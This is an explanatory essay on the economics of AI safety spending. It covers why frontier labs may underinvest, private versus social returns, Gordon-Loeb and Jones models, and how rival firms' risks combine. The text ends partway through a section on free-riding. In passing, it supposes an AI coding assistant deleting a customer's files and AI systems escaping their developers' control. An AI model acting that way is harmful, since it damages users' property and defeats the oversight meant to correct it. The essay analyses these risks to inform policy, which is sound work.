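# When AI safety spending pays for competing firms, and what happens to risk when safety measures are weak

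## What a firm gains and loses by spending on AI safety

AI safety spending is the money, computing power or time that a developer of artificial intelligence gives up to make its systems less likely to do harm. A few firms compete to build the most capable systems, known as the frontier. Economists who model these firms ask why one that fears a disaster might still spend nothing to prevent it. Most of the answer comes from comparing what the firm gives up for a precaution with what the firm itself, rather than everyone else, gains from it.

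A company can have a commercial incentive to advance technology that it fears. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Anthropic also said in the filing that its success is tied to having the best frontier models, and conceded that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

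Anthropic does spend on safety, so it is not the firm in the economists' question. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a month before Anthropic's S-1 filing, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. Economists are familiar with firms that want everyone to slow down but won't do it alone. Mowshowitz also argues that the filing understates what Anthropic would give up for safety, so it may be a poor guide to the company's real intentions.

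### What counts as safety spending, and what it displaces

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of practices that developers use to manage risk. Some are tests, such as red-teaming, in which a group plays the attacker and looks for ways to make a model misbehave. Others are safeguards around a finished model, such as vetting users or monitoring what the system does. These practices draw on research in areas such as interpretability, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings. A firm can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group, which adds little to salaries but may take a good deal of time.

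Much of what a firm spends on AI safety is compute, the processing power of its chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a lab's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to safety.

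The reference lab in Gan's model puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. It needs 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outdoes top experts. If the lab doubles the safety share to 10 percent by taking compute from customers, they lose a ninth of their compute and the research timetable doesn't change. If it takes the compute from capability research instead, research runs about 5 percent slower, because Gan assumes that its pace follows the square root of its compute, and the lab finishes roughly 18 days late. How much this delay matters depends on how close the nearest rival is.

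Firms' most visible worry about safety work is delay. A developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that firms will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. The leading labs must profit from that investment while keeping customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

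The line between safety spending and other spending is blurry. Legitimate safety research can also make models more capable, as Gan notes, and then part of the spending pays for itself. Estimates of the cost of safety therefore depend somewhat on what they include.

### Ordinary failures and shared catastrophes

If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer complains, wants a refund and perhaps moves to a competitor. Most of the loss from an ordinary failure like this falls on the firm and its customers, so the firm has a commercial reason to prevent such failures even if nobody there cares about safety for its own sake.

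A catastrophe harms more than the firm that causes it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms developing AI, where a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what is safe, so the trailing firm can lose all its future profits because its rival moved too fast. People outside the industry are harmed too, but neither firm's accounts include their losses.

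The firm responsible for the harm can also lose only so much, because it pays no further damages once it is bankrupt and has no customers to win back once it closes. Insurance might in principle cover the rest, but according to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of frontier AI, finds that catastrophic risks are particularly neglected and that competing firms mostly put off dealing with them.

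Many harms fall between these two. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that produces intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm, and the developer may never learn of it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the prospectus for covering AI's risks to shareholders and leaving out its risks to everybody else. A prospectus is meant to cover risks to shareholders, but a profit-seeking firm weighs harms in much the same way, caring less about the total size of a harm than about the part that affects the firm itself.

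### Private return, social return and equilibrium

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision. Safety spending that prevents a shared catastrophe has a large positive externality. The private return on that spending is what the firm gains from one more unit of it, compared with the unit's cost. The social return includes the gains to everyone affected.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. Firms A and B are each worth 100 if no disaster happens and nothing if one does. With no safety spending, the probability of a disaster that ruins both is 20 percent. Each firm can buy one safety measure for 6, and each measure lowers that probability by four percentage points. The table gives each firm's expected value after any safety spending.

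| | B buys the measure | B spends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A buys the measure | A: 82, B: 82 | A: 78, B: 84 |
| A spends nothing | A: 84, B: 78 | A: 80, B: 80 |

Take A's position. If B buys the measure, A gets 82 by buying too and 84 by spending nothing. If B spends nothing, A gets 78 by buying and 80 by not buying. A does better without the measure either way, and so does B. Both therefore spend nothing and end up with 80 each, although both would have had 82 if both had paid. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. (From here on, "equilibrium" means this.)

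In the table, a firm spends 6 to reduce the risk of disaster by four percentage points. Each firm has 100 at stake, so the reduction is worth 4 to the firm that pays for it and 4 to its rival, which pays nothing, for a combined gain of 8. If a disaster would also cost outsiders 1,000, they gain 40, which brings the total social return to 48.

Both firms in the example know that they face a one-in-five chance of ruin, and neither is reckless. More fear alone would not help. If the risk were 40 percent and the measure still removed only four percentage points, each firm would make the same choice. But if the measure removed eight points for the same price, each firm would gain 8 by spending 6, and both would buy it.

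Competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little because it does not capture all the value its safety work creates for others. The harms considered include toxic output and misinformation, which are closer to ordinary failures than to harms that would put both firms out of business.

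*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up to eliminate existential risk from AI. Even if the risk is around 1 percent, the bottom of the range of expert estimates, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year. Actual spending on safety and alignment research is close to zero percent of world output, so the paper concludes that there is a colossal underinvestment. But the estimate is for eliminating the risk entirely, which no one can currently buy. How much society should spend also depends on how much risk the available measures remove per dollar.

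### The notation

A single formula can hold most of this. Suppose a firm spends x on safety. It then faces a probability of disaster

p = p0 · exp(−a·x)

and chooses x to make its expected value as large as possible:

V(1 − p) − x

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the stake, what the firm loses if the disaster happens, in the same units as x (billions of dollars, say).
- p0 is the baseline risk, the probability of disaster if nobody spends anything on safety.
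- x is the firm's safety spending, with compute and staff time converted into money.
- a is effectiveness, the proportional fall in risk that one unit of spending buys. If a is 0.05 per billion dollars, each further billion removes about 5 percent of whatever risk remains.
- p is the risk left over. It shrinks as x grows and never quite reaches zero.

The term V(1 − p) is the stake multiplied by the chance of keeping it. The firm pays x whether or not a disaster happens.

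A firm might have a stake of $100 billion, a baseline risk of 10 percent, and safety measures with an effectiveness of 0.05 per billion dollars. Spending the first billion would lower the risk to about 9.5 percent, which is worth roughly half a billion to the firm, less than it costs. Each later billion would reduce risk by less, because it cuts about 5 percent of a smaller remaining risk. So the firm spends nothing, even though it expects a one-in-ten chance of losing its entire stake. If the measures were four times as effective, the first billion would return about $1.8 billion, and the firm would start spending. The spending threshold, the effectiveness below which a firm's best choice is to spend nothing, lies between these two levels.

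Suppose the disaster also costs other people $900 billion. With the weaker measures, the first $1 billion spent on safety then reduces total expected losses by about $4.9 billion, but the firm's own expected losses fall by only about half of what it spends.

In the formula, a higher baseline risk (p0) raises the return on a safety measure because the measure removes a fixed *proportion* of the risk. Baseline risk had no such effect in the table, where each measure removed a fixed number of percentage points. Which assumption is more accurate probably depends on the measure.

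In the formula, p depends only on the firm's own spending, but the risk of a shared catastrophe depends on everyone's choices, including those of rivals. The formula also treats the stake as fixed, although a firm that delays a product may have less left to protect. It leaves out the gains from customers who pay more for a safer product and from lawsuits avoided.

Time is also missing, whereas Gan uses a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs given that it has not yet occurred. In Gan's baseline, extra safety compute taken from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in a dangerous world and from 25 to 14 percent in a safer one, proportional falls of 32 and 44 percent. The policy cuts the accumulated hazard by nearly half in both worlds, but this reduces the final probability proportionally less when disaster is already likely. A constant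 a is therefore a reasonable approximation for small risks and a rougher one for large risks.

Firms also partly choose their baseline risk, p0. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI development depends on how developers train and test their models and whether they hold them back, and is not fixed in advance. The formula captures some of this through x, but a firm that builds a less capable model may also lower p0. Firms know neither p0 nor a with any precision. Bengio and colleagues find that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world remains limited.

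Finally, the formula assumes that the firm cares only about its own money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. The formula can represent such a firm if we add some of other people's losses to V. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much to add. Chakravorti objects that the company's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort rather than results.

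### What sets the private return

Whether safety spending pays off for a firm depends on how effective the measures are for their cost, how safe its rivals are, how much market position it loses by being careful, and how customers and courts reward that care. All four are hard to observe. Bengio and colleagues explain, for example, that courts may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice when developers, application builders and users all contributed to it.

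Safety measures may well be weak, which would affect all four considerations. Anthropic describes its safeguards as "incomplete" in its SEC filing and says that people have already circumvented them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A measure that removes little risk recovers little of its cost and does little about a danger that rivals also create. A firm that delays a release by a month loses the same market share however little safety it gains, and customers and courts have less reason to reward a precaution that hardly works.

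## How effective a safety measure must be to repay its cost

Take a firm with no rivals, so that the risk of disaster depends only on its own spending. (Rivals' safety also moves the spending threshold, but the rule is easier to see without them.) The firm should start spending if the first dollar saves it more than a dollar. One unit of spending removes a fraction a of the baseline risk p0, and the firm has V at stake, so the first unit saves it about a · p0 · V. Spending therefore starts only if

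a · p0 · V > 1

The product p0 · V is the firm's expected loss if it does nothing. The spending threshold is 1 divided by that loss.

Each further unit saves less, so the firm stops when one more unit saves exactly what it costs, which happens when a · p · V = 1. At that point the remaining risk is

p = 1/(aV)

and the firm has spent

x = ln(a · p0 · V)/a

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the stake is $100 billion and the baseline risk is 20 percent, so the expected loss is $20 billion. The effectiveness threshold is then 0.05 per billion dollars. At an effectiveness of 0.04, the firm spends nothing and the risk stays at 20 percent. At 0.10, it spends about $6.9 billion and the risk falls to 10 percent. Its expected loss falls by $10 billion, so it is about $3.1 billion better off after paying for safety.

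The formula for the remaining risk does not include the baseline risk. With an effectiveness of 0.10, a firm that faced a baseline risk of 40 percent instead of 20 percent would spend $13.9 billion instead of $6.9 billion and end up at the same 10 percent. But if effectiveness were only 0.02, the firm would spend nothing at either baseline, so doubling the baseline risk would double the final risk. A more dangerous technology therefore need not increase this firm's final risk, provided that its safety measures are effective enough to be worth buying.

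### Why a small safety budget is hard to interpret

Better measures don't always lead to more spending. The table keeps the same stake and baseline risk and changes only the effectiveness.

| Effectiveness (per $1 billion) | Firm's spending ($ billion) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.06 | 3.0 | 16.7% |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | 10% |
| 0.136 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 0.20 | 6.9 | 5% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 1% |
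| 5.00 | 0.9 | 0.2% |

Just above the threshold, making safety measures more effective makes more of them worth buying, so spending rises. Once the firm is removing most of the risk, further improvement mainly lets it achieve the same reduction for less money. At an effectiveness of 5, for example, less than $1 billion removes 99 percent of the risk. Spending peaks when a · p0 · V equals e (about 2.72), where the firm spends 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its expected loss.

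An outsider who learns only that this firm spends $3 billion on safety can't tell whether its remaining risk is 17 percent or 1 percent. A pledge to give safety a fixed share of compute, like OpenAI's 20 percent, is just as ambiguous. A firm might even cut its safety budget because its measures have improved. The outsider would also need evidence of what the spending achieves.

### Where society would spend and the firm would not

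Now suppose the disaster would cost society $10,000 billion in total, including the firm's $100 billion. The same rule gives a threshold for society of 0.0005, one hundredth of the firm's, because society would lose a hundred times as much.

| Effectiveness (per $1 billion) | Firm spends ($ billion) | Risk the firm accepts | Society would spend ($ billion) | Risk society would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
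| 0.0004 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 20% | 693 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 20% | 300 | 1% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 20% | 110 | 0.25% |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | 10% | 53 | 0.1% |

When a safety measure's effectiveness is between 0.0005 and 0.05, society would gain from spending on it but the firm would not. Above 0.05, the firm's own incentives lead it to spend, but it stops while the risk is still a hundred times higher than the level society would choose.

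### Jones's estimate for society as a whole

*The Economics of p(doom)* puts a price on eliminating existential risk from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out how much to spend when money can remove only part of the risk. Jones starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large. US agencies value a life at about $10 million in safety decisions, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

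In Jones's model, society chooses how much of its income to spend on safety instead of consumption. After some years it faces a single chance of extinction. In the notation used here, the risk is

p = (1 − φ) · p0 + φ · p0 · exp(−a·x)

The new symbol, φ, is the largest share of the risk that any amount of spending can remove. Jones uses ξ for the fraction of this removable risk that spending one full year's GDP would eliminate. The table gives the baseline values and the ranges that Jones uses in simulations.

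| Parameter | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Removable share of the risk (φ) | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| Removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP (ξ) | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

The best choice is to spend nothing if

ξ · T · WTP < 1

where WTP, the willingness to pay, is the value of the lives that society can expect to lose to the removable part of the risk, measured in years of GDP. This is the firm's rule again, with effectiveness multiplied by the expected loss that spending could prevent. After discounting, and allowing for the ten years that people will have lived by then, a life is worth about 120 years of one person's consumption. Multiplying by a 1 percent risk, half of it removable, gives a WTP of 0.6. With ξ at one half and T at ten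 years, the left side comes to 3, so society should spend.

Jones then considers what would bring the left side below 1, where the right amount to spend is zero. It would fall to 0.6 if the removable share were five times smaller or spending were five times less effective. A baseline risk of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent would also bring it below 1. The condition uses an approximation. Without it, the left side is about 4.2 in the baseline case, but a fivefold cut would still bring it below 1.

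At the baseline values, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Optimal spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the baseline risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if the removable share is 0.2. In Jones's results, optimal spending also rises and then falls with effectiveness, from 7.2 percent of GDP when ξ is 0.2 to 15.8 percent when it is 0.5 and 12.5 percent when it is 0.8.

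Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each parameter from its range with every value equally likely. One variation gives some weight to a future population as large as today's, and another allows a baseline risk of up to 10 percent.

| | Baseline ranges | Some weight on future people | Risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending (share of GDP) | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
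| Simulations where the best spending is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations where it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Under the baseline ranges, optimal spending falls between zero and 1 percent of GDP in fewer than 2 percent of the simulations, because it rises steeply once safety measures are effective enough to repay their cost. Usually, either the measures are too weak to justify any spending or society should spend more than any government has considered.

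How often optimal spending is zero depends on the ranges assumed for the parameters. The range for ξ matters a great deal. If a year's GDP would eliminate only a tenth of the removable risk, optimal spending would be zero at Jones's other baseline values. Adding Jones's modest weight on future people would triple the stake and make some spending worthwhile.

These results don't show what a firm would do, because Jones's decision-maker is in effect a social planner, who counts the lives of everyone now living and can draw on the whole economy. Jones calls the baseline selfish only because it ignores future generations. With US GDP at $29 trillion, the baseline effectiveness is about 0.000024 per billion dollars. That is around two thousand times too low for safety spending to pay for the firm with $100 billion at stake, yet the planner spends nearly a sixth of GDP. It is also below society's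 threshold in the earlier example, but the $10,000 billion at stake there is the value of only a million lives at $10 million each. Jones expects the labs' own choices to be inefficient because so much of the harm would fall on others, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

### The 37 percent rule in computer security

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) analyzes a single firm's version of this problem, which predates the current worry about AI. A company must decide how much to spend on protecting something like a customer list from attackers. It knows what a breach would cost and how likely one is if it does nothing more. It spends on extra security until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

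Gordon and Loeb work through two formulas for how spending reduces the probability of a breach. One is a power form,

p = p0/(1 + b·x)^c

and the other an exponential form,

p = p0^(1 + b·x)

where b and c measure how productive the spending is. In the power form, each further dollar removes a smaller proportion of the remaining risk than the last. The first dollar has an effectiveness of b · c, so the firm starts spending if b · c · p0 · V exceeds 1. Tsoy uses the same form for the cost of accidents with language models.

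The exponential form is the formula used throughout this section, except that its effectiveness is b · ln(1/p0), which shrinks towards zero as the baseline risk p0 approaches certainty. The firm therefore spends nothing on information that is already safe or almost sure to leak. In Gordon and Loeb's numerical example, with $400,000 at stake, security is worth buying only when the probability of a breach is between about 10 and 70 percent. They also describe a company trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many people may know about the plan that watching them all would cost more than the secrecy is worth.

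The earlier calculations held the effectiveness of safety measures fixed while the baseline risk rose, so a rising risk always encouraged spending. But if the most dangerous AI systems are also the hardest to make safe, a firm might sensibly protect its moderately dangerous products and do nothing about the most dangerous one.

For both forms, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, about 37 percent. Spending in the first table peaks at this limit, $7.4 billion against an expected loss of $20 billion. For the power form with c equal to 1, the maximum is 25 percent. The rule is still a standard reference point. For example, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates it before extending the model to attacks that come in clusters.

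Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds more generally. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proves that it does whenever each further dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before. It is reasonable to expect this condition to hold if protections work independently. An attack then succeeds only by getting past all of them, so each one multiplies the remaining risk by some factor. A sensible firm buys the best value first, so later purchases remove proportionally less per dollar. The argument is weaker for AI safety measures that share a weakness, since whatever defeats one may defeat the others.

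Without Lelarge's condition, the best level of spending can exceed the limit. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructs cases in which a large enough budget removes the risk entirely. The best level of spending can then approach 50 percent of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions, and nearly 100 percent if one technical assumption about smoothness is dropped. In the most extreme cases, each dollar removes almost the same number of percentage points of risk until none is left, so if the first dollar is worth spending, nearly every later dollar is too.

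Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed, but *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who responds to defenses and weighs costs and gains. It finds that a defender may do best to invest as much as the whole potential loss. This model fits an AI developer trying to stop deliberate misuse better than one trying to prevent accidents.

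*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later review of the model, notes that the 37 percent rule doesn't always hold. It also describes an extension that also counts the costs a breach imposes on other organizations and individuals. With those costs included, the limit in the earlier example would be 37 percent of society's expected loss, or $736 billion, instead of $7.4 billion. The rule therefore doesn't show that a firm spending a third of its own expected loss is spending enough.

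Gordon and Loeb also say they did not design the model for catastrophic losses. They assume the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome, an assumption they consider unrealistic when the loss is immense. A firm that dislikes risk would spend more.

There is little evidence about which formula fits real spending, even in computer security. Willemson's follow-up paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, discusses a Japanese study of email viruses that favored the exponential form, but calls this support "rather remote" because the study compared only Gordon and Loeb's two forms. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can directly observe a loss that did not happen, and AI developers have the same problem with disasters that have never occurred.

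### Measures that work only at a minimum scale

The spending threshold depends on the first dollar doing some good, which it doesn't for many precautions. A system that monitors half of a company's computers may achieve very little if an intruder can use the other half.

Suppose the firm with $100 billion at stake must spend $2 billion before a measure does anything, and after that its effectiveness is 0.10. The whole program costs $8.9 billion and lowers the expected loss by $10 billion, so it is worth buying. But a firm that looked only at the first billion would never begin, because that billion saves nothing. If the minimum were $4 billion, the program would cost $10.9 billion and the firm would do better to spend nothing, even though the measure's effectiveness is twice the ordinary threshold.

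A minimum scale also makes spending jump. With a minimum of $5 billion, the firm spends nothing until effectiveness reaches about 0.13, then spends more than $12 billion. That is about 62 percent of its expected loss, compared with the 37 percent limit. Gordon and Loeb anticipate this. Their limit applies to a firm that already has some security in place and faces no new fixed costs. With fixed costs, the share can be higher, and if those costs are large enough, the firm invests nothing.

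Society can justify a much larger fixed cost than a firm can. With $10 trillion at stake and an effectiveness of 0.10, a fixed cost of up to $1.9 trillion would be worth paying for society, but only up to about $3.1 billion for the firm. It is therefore unwise to leave large indivisible projects to a single firm, even one whose ordinary safety work pays for itself.

The value of protection can also grow with its scale because people respond to it. *Private investment and government protection* (Kousky, Luttmer and Zeckhauser, 2006) studies defenses such as levees around a low-lying city. If better defenses attract more private investment to the area, each further improvement is worth more than the last because there is more to protect, so V rises with x in the notation used here. A government that tested only a small improvement could wrongly conclude that a large one was not worth building.

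### Research that pays later

Some safety work barely reduces risk today but improves later measures. Interpretability research may be an example. The immediate effect of such work is below the threshold, so a firm that applied the rule mechanically would cancel it.

Gordon and Loeb's model can't represent this kind of research because it has only one period, in which the firm decides and the outcome follows immediately. Jones's model includes years of spending before the risk arrives, but money spent in the first year is no more effective than money spent in the last. We can value the research by comparing the firm's total costs (safety spending plus remaining expected loss) with and without the improvement it produces.

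Suppose today's measures have an effectiveness of 0.04. The firm buys none of them and faces an expected loss of $20 billion. If research raised effectiveness to 0.20, the firm would spend $6.9 billion on the improved measures and its expected loss would fall to $5 billion, for a combined total of $11.9 billion. It would therefore pay up to $8.1 billion for research that was certain to succeed, and up to $2 billion for research with a one-in-four chance of success. So a firm can have good reason to fund safety research even when it buys no existing safety measures.

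The research is worth much less if its results arrive late. If half of the 20 percent risk comes before the results do, the improved measures can reduce only the other half. The value of research that is certain to succeed then falls from $8.1 billion to about $1.5 billion. It falls by much more than half because, with less risk left to remove, the firm is closer to its threshold and gains little from crossing it.

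Research may also have to reach a minimum scale before it pays off for a firm. Raising effectiveness from 0.02 to 0.04 is worth nothing to the firm if progress stops there, because the firm still wouldn't buy the measures. If a second doubling raised effectiveness to 0.08, the two steps together would be worth about $1.6 billion to the firm. A firm that judged each step separately would never pay for the first. That first step alone is worth about $100 billion to society, which has $10,000 billion at stake.

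## How rivals' safety changes what a firm's own spending is worth

A firm can buy every worthwhile precaution and still lose everything because of another firm's mistake. How much this should discourage the firm from spending on safety depends on risk aggregation, the rule that combines several firms' safety levels into one probability of disaster.

Two firms, A and B, have the same stake V and the same baseline risk p0. A spends xA on safety, so its own risk is pA = p0 · exp(−a·xA), and B's own risk is pB. The table gives four rules for combining the two risks, where w is A's chance of winning the race between the firms. The last column uses the earlier stake of $100 billion and baseline risk of 20 percent. At those values, a firm without rivals has a spending threshold of 0.05.

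| What sets the risk | Probability of disaster | What A's first unit of spending saves A | A's threshold if B spends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any firm, independently | 1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB) | a · p0 · V · (1 − pB) | 0.0625 |
| Only the winner | w · pA + (1 − w) · pB | a · p0 · V · w | 0.10 if w is one half |
| The least safe firm | the larger of pA and pB | a · p0 · V if A is less safe than B, otherwise 0 | no effectiveness is high enough |
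| All firms' total spending | p0 · exp(−a · (xA + xB)) | a · p0 · V · exp(−a · xB) | 0.05 |

Firms' safety choices are strategic complements if a rival's safety raises the return on a firm's own safety spending, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that return. They are complements when any firm can cause the disaster or when the risk depends on the least safe firm, and substitutes when the risk depends on total safety spending. If only the winner's safety affects the risk, a rival's safety doesn't change the return on a firm's own spending, at least while the firm's chance of winning stays the same.

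### When any firm can cause the disaster

Suppose several firms each run an AI system that might escape their control, and these risks are independent. Theft of a dangerous model is similar, because it depends on each firm's own security. Firm A's precautions protect its stake only if firm B doesn't cause a disaster that destroys it. If B has a 20 percent chance of causing one, A's safety spending returns 80 percent of what it would if A were the only firm, so A's threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.0625.

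More rivals raise A's threshold further. If each rival has a 20 percent risk, the threshold is 0.12 with four rivals and 0.37 with nine. But the effect is small when the risks are small. Nine rivals with a 1 percent risk each would raise the threshold by less than 10 percent.

Firms above the threshold also spend a little less than they would alone. At an effectiveness of 0.10, each of two firms spends about $5.7 billion instead of $6.9 billion, which leaves its own risk of causing a disaster at 11.3 percent instead of 10 percent. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 21 percent.

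Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, found the same discount in airline security. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it has no time to screen bags arriving from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. In their numerical example, screening removes a 20 percent chance of losing 1,000, so it is worth 200 to an airline if the other airline screens too. If the other airline doesn't, there is a 10 percent chance that one of its bags will destroy the plane anyway, and screening is worth only 180. Because screening costs 185, each airline screens only if it expects the other to.

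Whether the discount keeps growing with the number of firms depends on how far one failure can spread. A bomb explodes only once, so with many airlines a dangerous bag is unlikely to end up on any particular plane. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, an airline that screens bags when none of its many rivals do would still keep at least 37 percent of the benefit. A shared AI catastrophe is more like a computer virus, which can spread from one machine to every other on the network, so that the value of protecting a single machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected ones grows.

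This assumes that the firm spends money on safety up front. Often a cautious firm instead gives up future profit, which a disaster would also destroy. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an essay on modeling AI governance, gives an example in which a firm can triple its payoff by taking a risk that has a one-in-two chance of leaving everyone with nothing. Taking the risk raises the firm's expected payoff from 1 to 1.5 if the rival plays safe, and from 0.5 to 0.75 if the rival also takes it. The rival's risk-taking halves the firm's expected payoff from either choice, so it doesn't change which choice is better.

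The same thing happens in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), where a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all and caution makes a lab finish later. A rival's danger reduces the benefits and drawbacks of caution in equal proportion, so one lab's restraint affects the others only by changing their odds of winning the commercial prize. When labs start out level, a little restraint by one leads the others to slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs, and to speed up if the prize is smaller than that. With three labs the cutoff is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so a small change by one lab gets no response from the others. Shared danger alone is therefore not a good reason to expect restraint to spread.

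### How one firm's investment can tip others

When safety choices are complements, one firm's change of policy can lead others to follow, which economists call tipping. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, work out who has to move first. In their computer example, three owners share a network and none has bought protection. For the first two, protection costs 85 and removes a 10 percent chance of losing 1,000. Each of their machines has a 10 percent chance of infecting the whole network, compared with 50 percent for the third.

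When nobody is protected, protection is worth 45 to each of the first two owners. If the third owner buys it, its value to each of them doubles to 90, and both buy it too. If one of the first two bought first instead, the value to the other would rise only to 50. Purchases can also spread in stages. If the second owner's cost were 95, that owner would buy only after the third and then the first had bought, when protection would be worth 100.

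Heal and Kunreuther prove that when each party endangers all the others equally, the smallest group that can tip the rest into investing in safety consists of the parties that impose the most risk on others. For AI, this suggests that a regulator who wants safety spending to spread should begin with the most dangerous developer, which may also be the least willing to invest.

Heal and Kunreuther show in *Supermodularity and Tipping* that a form of complementarity is enough to make tipping possible. Even so, one firm's safety can have a modest effect on another's spending. Suppose A's measures have an effectiveness of 0.06, so that A spends nothing while B's independent risk is 20 percent. If a regulator forced B's risk down to 10 percent, A would spend only about $1.3 billion, lowering its own risk from 20 to 18.5 percent. The computer owners respond so strongly because the third machine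 is very dangerous and protection is all-or-nothing.

### When only the winner can cause a disaster

Some imagined AI disasters require a system far ahead of every other, such as one able to seize control of a country. If the first firm to build such a system ends the race, only that firm's precautions matter, so A's safety spending is wasted whenever B wins. Each firm's threshold is 0.10 when two evenly matched firms compete and 0.25 when five do.

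*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly like a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to reach key capabilities collects most of the rewards. But a firm that loses the commercial race may still own a model capable of great harm, so the losers' safety matters even in a winner-take-all market.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, compare this rule with independent risks. In their model, firms divide computing power between performance and safety. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses d if there is one. With A's performance held fixed, their payoffs imply that an increase in the probability that A's own system is safe is worth, per unit,

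(w + d) · (1 − pB) if either firm can cause the disaster

w · (1 + d) if only the winner can

Suppose the firms are evenly matched and B has a 20 percent risk. If A cares only about the prize (d = 0), safety is worth 0.4 under independent risks and 0.5 under the winner-only rule. If a disaster would cost A as much as the prize is worth, the figures are 1.2 and 1.0. A firm with a lot to lose from a disaster therefore has more reason to be careful when losing firms can also cause one than when only the winner can.

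The choice of rule also affects which firm a government should help. Jensen and colleagues let one firm buy computing power more cheaply than its competitor and solve numerically for the equilibrium. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one firm thinks safety is far easier than the other does, it is better to subsidize the firm that thinks safety is hard. If both firms can cause a disaster, this is no longer reliably true. A likely reason is that the subsidy puts the other firm under more pressure to cut corners on safety, and that firm can now cause a disaster even if it loses.

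### Free-riding on shared safety work

If firm A publishes a better way to detect deception in AI models, firm B can use it without paying for the research. Risk then depends on the firms' total spending. This is less true of safeguards built for one company's model, which do little for other companies' models.

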